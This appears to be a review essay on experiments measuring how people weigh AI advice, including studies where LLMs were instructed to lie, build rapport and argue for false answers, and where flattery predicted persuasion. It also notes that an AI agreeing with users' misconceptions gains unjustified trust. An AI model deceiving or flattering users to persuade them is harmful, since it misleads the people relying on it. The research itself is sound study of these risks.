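With bare verdicts, people who saw a wrong one believed false headlines 0.71 points more than people who saw a right one. Explanations widened this gap to 1.03 points. For true headlines, the gap grew from 1.01 to 1.41. So the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the AI's influence, much as in the health study, but the explanations made wrong verdicts more damaging. (The paper's text gives larger effects for true headlines, but those figures are interaction coefficients, which measure how far the effects differ from those for false headlines.)

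In a separate set of trivia questions, explanations made no detectable difference. Wrong verdicts alone had a large effect there, perhaps because people knew less about the answers and had little basis for doubting the AI.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Honest explanations changed ratings by an average of 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones, while deceptive explanations changed them by 0.94 and 0.68. But this comparison was not preregistered, and it does not show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move at most one point towards an honest verdict but three towards a deceptive one. If people's initial ratings were mostly on the correct side, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if both kinds were equally convincing. Weight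 on advice would be a fairer test because it accounts for how far each rating could move.

### Absurd, invalid and merely false

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logic, calling an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict and invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. People believed false headlines 0.92 points more after deceptive feedback than after honest feedback when the explanations were valid, and 0.57 points more when they were invalid (p = 0.02 for the difference). So some readers seem to have noticed that the reasons did not support the conclusion, but invalid explanations did not backfire.

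This result is fairly fragile. Validity had no significant effect for trivia, and its effects on true and false headlines did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). The paper is also inconsistent about whether the analysis included people who saw no explanations. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to question a tempting first answer, were not detectably better at resisting deceptive explanations.

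An example from Danry and colleagues' introduction helps to show the different ways a reason can be bad. An AI defending the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis might say that two production steps, lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography, release large amounts of greenhouse gas. This reason is merely false. Manufacturers do use both processes, and if those processes released enough gas, the claim would be true. An invalid reason might be that vaccine factories operate in many countries, which is true but doesn't show that they cause much warming. An absurd reason might be that vaccines make the clouds jealous.

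The squirrel text was absurd but not especially illogical. If laptops had feelings about their price, that would be a reason to sell for $300. Readers could reject it without using logic because they know that laptops have no feelings. Rejecting the reason about factories requires asking whether it supports the claim, and some people will not bother. Readers can reject the reason about freeze-drying only if they know how much gas the process releases or look it up, and nothing in the wording suggests that they should.

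## Does a record of bad advice make people discount the next piece?

When nothing in the wording of advice suggests that it is wrong, the adviser's track record may be the reader's only warning. Someone who doesn't know how much gas freeze-drying releases can still remember that the same chatbot was wrong about other things. To test whether people use this record, Landes and colleagues had a chatbot give plainly useless answers before a sensible one. Jones and colleagues had an LLM argue for false answers in four conversations before a final test.

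### Interpretive dance, then sensible advice

In Study 2 by Landes and colleagues, 490 participants in the UK followed the same steps as in Study 3. They answered a dilemma, read three answers from AdviceAI and then answered the dilemma again with its advice. One group read answers that were as useful as those in Study 3. For the other group, Landes and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all". When someone in the second group asked how to handle teammates who don't do their share of a project, AdviceAI suggested choosing an anthem for the project, buying potted plants and holding "daily interpretive dance sessions".

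After AdviceAI had answered two of their own questions, participants rated its advice on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 38 in the useful group and −33 in the useless group. After a third answer, participants returned to their dilemma, and AdviceAI gave them one of the sensible texts from Study 1, either altruistic or selfish, so the quality of its advice no longer depended on the group. The table gives the average change in participants' answers, calculated from the published regression. Positive numbers are moves towards the altruistic option.

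| Earlier advice | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

The gap, which measures AdviceAI's influence, was 5.3 points larger after useless advice than after useful advice. The standard error was 5.1, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The 95% interval runs from about 15 points more influence after useless advice to about 5 points less. Five points is roughly a fifth of AdviceAI's influence after useful advice, so useless advice is unlikely to have reduced its influence by more than that, though it could have reduced it by less.

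This result is stronger than the size of the study would suggest. With that standard error, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a discount only if it was about 14 points, or 60% of the effect. But the estimate fell on the opposite side of zero from a discount, so the interval excludes even discounts much smaller than that. A larger repeat could still find a modest discount.

The final advice, a single sensible answer, also raised AdviceAI's average quality rating from −33 to 1 in the useless group, while the rating in the useful group fell from 38 to 31. People in the useless group still trusted AdviceAI less than those in the useful group and said they were less willing to follow its advice, although the final advice had moved them at least as far.

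The cover story may have contributed to this, because people who think they are testing a chatbot may be more likely than ordinary users to judge each answer on its own.

### Four conversations and a final test

Advice to fix a group project with interpretive dance is easy to reject without expert knowledge. Jones and colleagues studied errors that are harder to notice. The students in their study first answered 30 two-option questions, many with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, was the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? (The answer is day 9.) Students got about 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

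For the first four conversations, the researchers picked the two right answers and the two wrong answers that each student was most sure of. The LLM agreed with the student in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. One version of the LLM was always right, so it supported the student's right answers and argued against the wrong ones. A second version was always wrong and did the reverse, and a third was right half the time.

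All three versions therefore agreed with students equally often. This matters because people who never learn the right answers may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. For this reason, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, expected people to prefer advisers who agree with them, but less so when they receive feedback.

The fifth and last conversation was the test, and in it the LLM always argued against the student's first answer. The LLM in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its instructions allowed it to lie, told it to build rapport and forbade it to change sides. The students read only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and that they should think critically. The table shows the persuasion rates in the fifth conversation. "Outcome feedback" means that people learned the correct answer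 after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Person's view of the last question | Outcome feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, LLM | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, LLM | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, LLM | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, LLM | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
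| 3, one-line hint | Sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, LLM | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### Experiment 1: people who learn the answers

The 123 students in Experiment 1 took the LLM's record into account. On the last question, the LLM that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, compared with 61% for the one that had always been wrong. The LLM that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Students' confidence moved 48 points towards the LLM's answer after a perfect record and 19 points, about 60% less, after a record of only errors.

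The 61% is still surprisingly high. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other option. Students who expected the LLM to be wrong a fifth time should have kept their first answer. Yet the students switched significantly more often than the 40% the researchers expected by chance. Four errors may not have convinced them that a fifth would follow, though, and they had little confidence in their own answers.

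The students had noticed the errors, and rated the always-wrong LLM's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right one. They were less sure why it made them, and rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely. The LLM had in fact been following such instructions, and GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly if asked.

Other research also finds that people who get feedback adjust how they use advice, though not enough. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports an experiment in which people learned about seven kinds of adviser only through feedback on each trial. Advice raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points on average, and by 16 points when the adviser was more accurate than they were. They would have gained more by combining the advice with their own judgment optimally.

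Money might have made the students more careful, but Jones and colleagues did not pay them for correct answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments with 3,132 people in which the researchers made sure the AI's advice was wrong. People sought and followed the advice less when the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without access to AI.

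### Experiment 2: people who never find out

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 new students but without feedback, and the effect of the record disappeared. The LLM persuaded 90% of students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. Persuasion rates this high leave little room for a good record to help, but confidence scores also showed little difference, with an estimated advantage of 1.5 points for a perfect record and a rough 95% interval from −10 to 13. After a perfect record, the LLM moved confidence by 46 points in total, so a bad record is unlikely to reduce its influence by more than about a quarter.

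Jones and colleagues describe this as a failure to adjust to the LLM's reliability. But the LLM's record may not have looked bad to the students. In two of the opening conversations, the always-wrong LLM agreed with a wrong answer that the student was already sure of, so the student had no reason to notice a mistake. In the other two, it argued against a right answer and persuaded the student 53% of the time. If students who changed their minds believed that the LLM was right, it seemed right in an average of about 3.1 of the four conversations.

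The always-right LLM won 83% of its disagreements, so by the same reasoning it probably seemed right to students in about 3.7 of its 4 conversations. The always-wrong LLM probably seemed right in about 3.1, though it was wrong in all 4. The students' ratings fit these estimates. When asked how often the adviser had been incorrect, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often), they gave the always-right LLM 3.0 and both the always-wrong and half-right LLMs 4.0.

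Few of the students in Experiment 2 can have known how terrible the record was. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a terrible record can stay hidden, and it is much weaker evidence that people ignore a record they know is bad.

In other settings, people have learned which advisers were better without feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss one such experiment, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people guessed the years of historical events. Someone who roughly knows when the US Constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a terrible guess. A wrong answer to a two-option question is rarely that obvious, and an LLM can explain away one that is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Experiment 2. People received simple two-way recommendations from an AI without feedback and, on average, did not learn over time.

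### Experiment 3: talking people out of right answers

Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, and the last questions in both were ones on which students were easy to persuade. In Experiment 3, they therefore randomised which students got feedback, and the LLM's last argument was against the correct answer each student was most sure of.

A record of errors again made the LLM less persuasive, but clearly so only when students received feedback. With feedback, the LLM persuaded 67% of students after a perfect record and 21% after a record of errors. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. With about 50 students in each group, that reversal is probably noise, but a rough 95% interval still puts the advantage of a perfect record without feedback at no more than 10 percentage points, compared with 46 points with feedback.

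Feedback raised the always-right LLM's persuasion rate from 38% to 67%, about as much as it lowered the always-wrong LLM's rate. For answers that people feel sure of, a confirmed good record therefore seems to add influence. This complicates Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in LLMs appears to start high and "is lost rather than gained".

Some of that gain may come from students losing confidence in their own answers. Whichever LLM they talked to, they learned from feedback that two of their four confident answers in the opening conversations were wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes giving people feedback on their own answers, on the AI's, or on both, which would help separate the effect of learning about their own accuracy from that of learning about the AI's.

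Paying attention to a record can also mislead people. These students had good grounds to trust the LLM, which had been right four times out of four, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer because of it.

The record also mattered for students who saw only one-line hints, although hints were much less persuasive than conversations overall. With feedback, a perfect record raised the hints' persuasion rate from 6% to 25%. A one-line message can't build rapport, so a record can matter simply because people use it to judge how reliable an answer is.

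Whether the record matters more in conversation than for hints depends on how its effect is measured. In percentage points, the effect was 46 in conversation and 19 for hints. In odds, the effects were similar, with a perfect record multiplying the odds of persuasion by about 8 in conversation and about 5 for hints. Jones and colleagues had planned to compare odds and found no significant difference. On the confidence scale, the effect was larger in conversation, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

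### Experiment 4: AI and human advisers

Experiment 4 tested 386 US adults with an average age of 37 instead of students, and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Some participants talked to the LLM and others to another participant, who had the same instructions as the LLM to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Each adviser had been right in either all or half of the opening conversations.

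On the last question, the LLM persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a half-right record. Human advisers benefited only slightly from a perfect record, persuading 51% of people compared with 45% after a half-right record. The effect was significantly larger for the LLM (p = 0.002). An exploratory comparison also suggests that the LLM gained from being right. It persuaded 74% of people in first conversations where its side did not depend on its record, and 90% at the end of a perfect record (p = 0.04).

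This does not show that people care about an AI's record but not a person's. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own earlier answer. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One defended the right answer about a balloon in an accelerating car by claiming that helium "makes it defy gravity". Someone who hears this and then learns that the answer was right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky.

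The ratings support this reading. When advisers had perfect records, people thought the human (2.8 out of 7) and the AI (2.4) had made mistakes about equally often. But they rated the human's reliability at 4.3 and the AI's at 5.4. To test whether an adviser being human matters in itself, researchers would have to use human experts or give people the same messages under different names.

The LLM was also more persuasive in first conversations, before any adviser had a record. When the adviser disagreed, the LLM persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found a similar advantage over human advisers who had a financial incentive. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points,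 and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The human advisers also changed people's choices, but significantly less.

### When it helps to be right

An adviser with a bad record might still lose influence if people notice, each time, that its arguments are false. Jones and colleagues measured how much more persuasive true answers were than false ones, which they call a truth advantage. They pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which the LLM disagreed with the person and the side it argued did not depend on its record. The LLM persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

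Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The table shows the persuasion rates that the researchers' model predicts.

| Person's initial confidence | LLM argues for the truth | LLM argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

People who were right were harder to talk out of their answer the more confident they were, perhaps because they knew something that the LLM's argument contradicted, but confidence made almost no difference to how often people who were wrong switched to the right answer. Even so, the model predicts that 60% of people who are right and 90% sure will switch to the wrong answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers that students and other participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

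Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found much the same among 3,996 Americans who were each uncertain about a conspiracy theory. Each person discussed the theory with an LLM that argued for or against it. The LLMs could raise average belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief.

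People apparently need to hear an argument before they can find fault with it. In the opening rounds of Experiment 3, students without feedback sided with the LLM in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. This supports Zhang's exploratory finding that written justifications help people tell correct advice from incorrect, although they may also make wrong advice more persuasive.

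The truth advantage may come partly from LLMs failing to keep up a false argument. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to claim that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Excluding all conversations with a concession narrows the overall advantage to 81% against 73%, just short of statistical significance, but does not weaken the link with confidence.

The students who resisted false arguments did not become warier of the LLM. In Experiment 2, students who received no feedback kept their own answers in about half of their disagreements with the always-wrong LLM during the opening conversations, yet it was as persuasive as the other LLMs in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

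### Flattery and resistance

In conversation, an adviser can also persuade people in ways that have nothing to do with the truth. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking on a sample that it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. After adjusting for the other tactics, the odds of persuasion were 1.83 times as high when the LLM complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning. If an LLM persuaded 70% of people without such compliments, that corresponds to about 81% with them.

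An LLM might compliment people who have already changed their minds ("you're spot on!"). To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the LLM's first message and allowed for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery still predicted success, with 2.49 times the odds, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so the link may not be causal. Flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive while using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

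Misleading statements also predicted success, though the human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Conceding that the person had a point ("I get why you'd think that, but...") predicted failure in the simpler analysis, but the link was unclear once the researchers controlled for the other tactics.

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking hard were persuaded by the LLM about 4 percentage points less often. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but they were no better at resisting the LLM.

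### Why the two papers differ

The two papers disagree about how much a bad record matters when people know about it, though both can give the impression that an AI's record hardly matters. In Experiments 1 and 3 by Jones and colleagues, a confirmed record of errors removed about 60% of the LLM's effect on confidence. In Study 2 by Landes and colleagues, people had seen for themselves that AdviceAI was useless, yet they probably discounted its advice by no more than about a fifth. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

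Differences between the participants are unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. Landes and colleagues recruited UK adults with an average age of 39, and most of the students in the other paper were about 21, but the US adults in Experiment 4 also discounted advice from an LLM that had been right only half the time. The conversations are not a good explanation either, because the record also mattered when the advice was a one-line hint.

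It may matter more whether the past errors were on the same subject as the new advice. Outcome feedback showed students that the LLM was bad at the kind of question they were about to discuss. AdviceAI's suggestions about dancing and potted plants showed that it was bad at solving practical problems, but not that it had the wrong view of promises. No one could tell the participants afterwards that its moral advice had been incorrect, either.

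But a known reason for distrust can also have no effect when one option is clearly better. Greubel and colleagues told some people that a bank had provided the chatbot and had an interest in which fund they chose, but this did not reduce the chatbot's influence. A conflict of interest differs from a record of errors, though, because people may still expect a bank's chatbot to get its facts right.

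The most important difference is probably the quality of the final advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the last argument came from the same LLM with the same instructions as the earlier ones, and a false argument looked much like a true one, so the record was the best clue students had. AdviceAI's last answer, by contrast, looked nothing like its earlier ones. Anyone could see that it was about the dilemma and made sense, so the earlier nonsense was a poor guide to its quality.

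## Why can a long record count for little and one strange mistake for a lot?

An adviser's errors should make people trust it less, but how much less depends on what they believed beforehand. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved various school maths problems. On average, they gave it an 80% chance, close to its actual success rate of 82%. Suppose someone starts with the same expectation and the AI then makes four errors in a row.

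### What four errors should do

Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like a tally of right and wrong answers. Someone with the belief Beta(8,2) trusts the adviser about as much as if they had seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones, so they expect it to be right 80% of the time. Each right answer adds one to the first number, and each error adds one to the second. Four errors turn Beta(8,2) into Beta(8,6), and the expected accuracy falls to 8/14, or 57%.

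Beta(4,1) also gives an expected accuracy of 80%, but the belief is less firm because it is based on less experience. Four errors lower the expected accuracy to 4/9, or 44%.

| Starting belief | Expected accuracy at first | After four errors | After four right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, Beta(4,1) | 80% | 44% | 89% |
| Firm, Beta(8,2) | 80% | 57% | 86% |
| Very firm, Beta(80,20) | 80% | 77% | 81% |

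An adviser with a 57% chance of being right is still slightly better than a coin toss. If the chance is 44%, someone with no view of their own on a two-option question should pick the option the adviser argued against, which is 56% likely to be right. Someone whose belief about the adviser rests on the equivalent of a hundred earlier answers should barely change it after four errors. So people who keep listening after four errors aren't necessarily making a mistake.

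People who have a view should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than they are (assuming their mistakes are independent). In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, students felt about 95% sure of their last answer. If that confidence had been justified, they should have kept their answer even when an LLM that had just been right four times disagreed. But across the experiments, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. A student who knew this should have followed the LLM with the perfect record, and been almost indifferent between their own answer and that of an adviser with an expected accuracy of 57%.

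These figures treat the errors as honest. Suppose instead that a person sees a 5% chance that the adviser lies every time, and a 95% chance that it is an honest adviser with an accuracy of 80%. An honest adviser of this kind would make four errors in a row with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so:

P(liar, given four errors) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.97

This person should now do the opposite of almost anything the adviser recommends. A small suspicion of bad faith therefore makes a short record count for far more than it would under either the loose or the firm belief.

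In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, where students learned the correct answers, the LLM moved their confidence by 48 points after four right answers and by 19 after four errors. If students had no view of the last question, started from Beta(8,2) and heard only a bare answer, the shifts should have been 36 and 7 points. Both observed shifts are 12 points larger, which could be the effect of the LLM's argument. Adding the same 12 points to the prediction for an LLM that had been right half the time gives 33, close to the experiment's estimate of about 30. The fit may be partly luck, since many starting beliefs are possible, but it suggests that students who knew the record reacted to it fairly sensibly. It remains to be explained why a bad record had no detectable effect on students who received no feedback, or on people in Study 2 by Landes and colleagues who had seen AdviceAI recommend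 interpretive dance.

### Why a bad record may not register

The simplest explanation for the students without feedback is that they didn't notice most of the errors. That can't explain Study 2, where people rated the useless answers very poorly.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that trust in LLMs starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. Dreyfuss and Raux's data fit the first claim. When people predicted how ChatGPT would do on a maths problem, 43% of their answers were exactly 100%, compared with 14% when they predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Someone who is already certain can't become more certain, so a good record will add little. But high initial trust also has more room to fall, so it can't explain why a bad record subtracts little. Trust would have to be firm as well as high, as in the last row of the table. People who have used ChatGPT for years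 might trust it that firmly, but the participants in Study 2 evidently didn't extend that trust to AdviceAI, or they would have rated it better.

A fluent argument probably helps to hide individual errors when they happen, but it doesn't seem to make people forget errors they know about. *Trust is a two way street* reviews research showing that people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two are weakly related at best and some advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. LLMs usually sound sure of themselves. But among students who received feedback, the adviser's record had at least as large an effect in conversation as it did for one-line hints. If fluency made people forget the record, the effect should have been smaller in conversation.

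Landes and colleagues' explanation is that people judge each response separately. This would be reasonable if people weighed the reasons given, because a good argument is just as good when a liar makes it. But people would also ignore the record if they only checked whether each message looked competent, and that explanation fits the results with filler text better.

Good reasons also don't always make the source irrelevant, because most arguments contain claims that the reader has to take on trust. Anyone can judge whether an uncle is likely to forgive a broken promise, and it doesn't matter who raises the question. But if an LLM explains a physics problem by making a claim about air pressure, a student who can't check the claim needs to know how reliable the LLM is, even if the rest of the argument is flawless. The LLM's record should therefore count for much more in the physics case, which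 is roughly what the two papers found.

### Vigilance towards sources and content

In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against being misinformed. They distinguished vigilance towards the source (whether the speaker is competent and means well) from vigilance towards the content (whether the claim fits what the listener already believes). The two can conflict. If a trusted friend makes an implausible claim, the listener has to reject the claim, trust the friend less or give up a belief.

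An online commentary, *Decision-making for a social world*, uses this idea to explain why people give their own opinions more weight than advice. People's own minds work for their benefit, but others may want to mislead them, so it makes evolutionary sense to discount what others say. But heavy discounting wastes good advice. The commentary presents argument as the remedy, because listeners who can follow an argument can accept its conclusion without trusting the speaker much. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these defences work well and that people are much less gullible than commonly believed.

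The experiments with AI only partly support this. Readers rejected the advice about squirrels, which contradicted things everyone knows. But checking for obvious errors is about the least demanding form of vigilance towards content. It misses false claims that contradict nothing the reader knows, and LLMs can produce such claims on almost any subject. When readers can't spot the false claims, an argument helps an untrustworthy adviser the same way it helps an honest stranger, by making trust less necessary.

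The two kinds of vigilance should also be connected, because someone who is sure that a claim is false has learned something about the reliability of whoever made it. The students who resisted the always-wrong LLM's false arguments did not become warier of it, but people have sometimes made this connection with human advisers.

### How people learn about human advisers

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people formed an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. Three studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People distinguished good advice from poor, but according to Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, they discounted both. Jones and colleagues cite the 2000 paper as evidence that people can adapt to an adviser's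 quality without explicit feedback, while *Psychology of advisor choice* cites it as evidence that they can learn from feedback.

People can learn about an adviser without feedback more easily when the answers are dates or other numbers, because a wildly wrong answer can be obvious. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. Two-option questions don't provide this cue, because the advice can only match a person's answer or differ from it.

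People also treated human advice more cautiously from the start. In Yaniv's first study, 30 students received estimates from other students and gave them an average weight of 0.27, even though accurate answers earned a bonus. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If that is right, an LLM that explains its answer removes part of the cause of this caution, even if the explanation is false.

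Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, compared learning with and without feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and said which had more. They then heard an adviser's opinion and answered again. The feedback was a tone, which half of the 46 participants heard whenever their final answer was wrong. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. The advisers were computer-controlled, but participants saw their photographs and heard them speak. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, and each gave advice about 100 times.

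More accurate advisers had more influence, and feedback did not significantly change this effect. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But accuracy significantly affected influence even among people who got no feedback, so they had learned something about the advisers without it.

Pescetelli and Yeung think that people learn from agreement. If a person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and they make their mistakes independently, they will agree at this rate:

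agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on about 54%. Nobody could detect such a small gap in four encounters, but it might become noticeable over a hundred. Disagreement is more informative when you are confident, because an adviser who contradicts something you are sure of is more likely to be wrong than one who contradicts a guess.

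The same formula shows why this method could not have worked for the students in the study by Jones and colleagues. They did no better than guessing, and when a is one half, the agreement rate is also one half, however accurate the adviser is. Their confidence didn't help either, because every version of the LLM agreed with exactly half of their confident answers in the opening conversations. The experiments don't show that people are worse at learning about AI advisers than about human ones, because the students lacked the useful cue and the hundred chances to use it that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had.

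Learning from agreement can also badly mislead people when an adviser makes the same mistakes they do. In a second experiment with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement rate separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it shared most of their errors. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time.

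Without feedback, participants rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy slightly affected how much the advice influenced them (p = 0.05), but agreement affected it more. Even with feedback, when advisers were equally accurate, people preferred those who agreed with them more often. An AI that shares its users' misconceptions, or tends to tell them they are right, could gain unjustified trust in the same way.

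### Two strange answers about parenting

In the cases so far, people mostly learned too little from errors, but Dreyfuss and Raux found a case in which people seem to have learned too much. They worked with ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Its chatbot, Dewey, matches each question to answers that staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

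The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same question and got equally useless answers, one stranger than the other. For example, someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where to install a car seat, or which brand of baby food is best. To measure strangeness, the researchers asked other parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way. Parents also rated how useful each answer was, and the researchers kept only pairs with the same median rating.

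In the main experiment, 905 people who had or were expecting children read five conversations. The first three answers were useful, and the last two were useless. For 451 people the useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other 454 they were strange ones. In both groups, the useless answers lowered people's estimates of how often Dewey would answer correctly, but the drop was 80% larger for the strange ones, and the drop in trust was 75% larger.

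Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. The share choosing Dewey was 49% after the reasonable errors and 39% after the strange ones, a difference of 10 percentage points with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 16. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the group that saw reasonable errors and 1.3% of the group that saw strange ones used the chatbot. The result for the links is much more reliable, because those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, and the researchers identified them by IP address, which would miss anyone who switched to another network.

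Both groups were judging the same chatbot but gave different estimates, so at least one group was wrong. The mistake may have been reasonable, though, because participants didn't know how Dewey chose its answers, and in many systems a reply about baby food to a question about car seats would signal a serious fault.

### Expecting an AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the result with a theory they call human projection. The first of its two parts is that people judge an adviser as if it had a single level of ability, which makes some failures more revealing than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser is equally likely to be able or weak. Able advisers fail 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while weak advisers fail 20% and 70%. After a failure on a hard question, the probability that the adviser is able is 40/110, or about 36%. After a failure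 on an easy one, it is only 2/22, or about 9%.

This is a good way to judge people. The second part of the theory is that people also apply it to AI, using human difficulty as a guide to what the AI finds difficult:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. It is 0 for someone who judges AI entirely on its own terms and 1 for someone who assumes that AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with. A strange mistake counts against the AI in the same way as a mistake on an easy task. If no sensible person would confuse car seats with baby food, someone with a high λ who sees Dewey do so will conclude that it is incompetent.

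Dreyfuss and Raux could test this precisely with the maths problems because the version of ChatGPT they used, from August 2023, did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. People nevertheless expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. After seeing it fail on one problem, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for humans, but the effect was modest. Going by the published regression, a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. For human problem-solvers, the difference was about 11 points.

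The harm from projection depends on the AI. Current models would solve almost all of these problems. Projection would be a sound method if a model failed most often on the tasks people find hardest, but it misleads people when an AI is excellent at some difficult tasks and unreliable at some simple ones.

### When a long record doesn't help

Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. If they see it beat humans at a difficult task, they may infer that it has more ability and so must be better at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that, given two kinds of task, someone who projects completely will end up using an AI for both or for neither.

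To test this, the researchers gave participants 60 maths problems, one at a time. Half were grade-school problems, of which humans solved 78% and the AI 66%. The rest were high-school problems, of which humans solved 23% and the AI again 66%. Participants assigned each problem to a human or the AI, then saw whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to use humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

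For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and seemed to type out its answers. The other 58 read about a "black box" in wording that avoided any comparison with a person. After all 60 problems, 34% of the people who dealt with Morgan gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who dealt with the black box (p = 0.016). Fewer people chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%; p = 0.046).

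A third of the first group had a long record of the AI's results and still gave it the problems that humans did better on. This mistake lost them only about 1.2 correct answers out of 20. It was also easy to make, because participants saw how the AI did only on problems they had given it. Someone who rarely tried Morgan on easy problems had little chance to discover its weakness. And since most people chose the best plan, complete projection can't be common.

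The benefit of the black box is less certain than it looks from the p-values. In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but not more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that these participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they added the school levels and ran the experiment again. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first results, and the second sample was small.

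### Algorithm aversion

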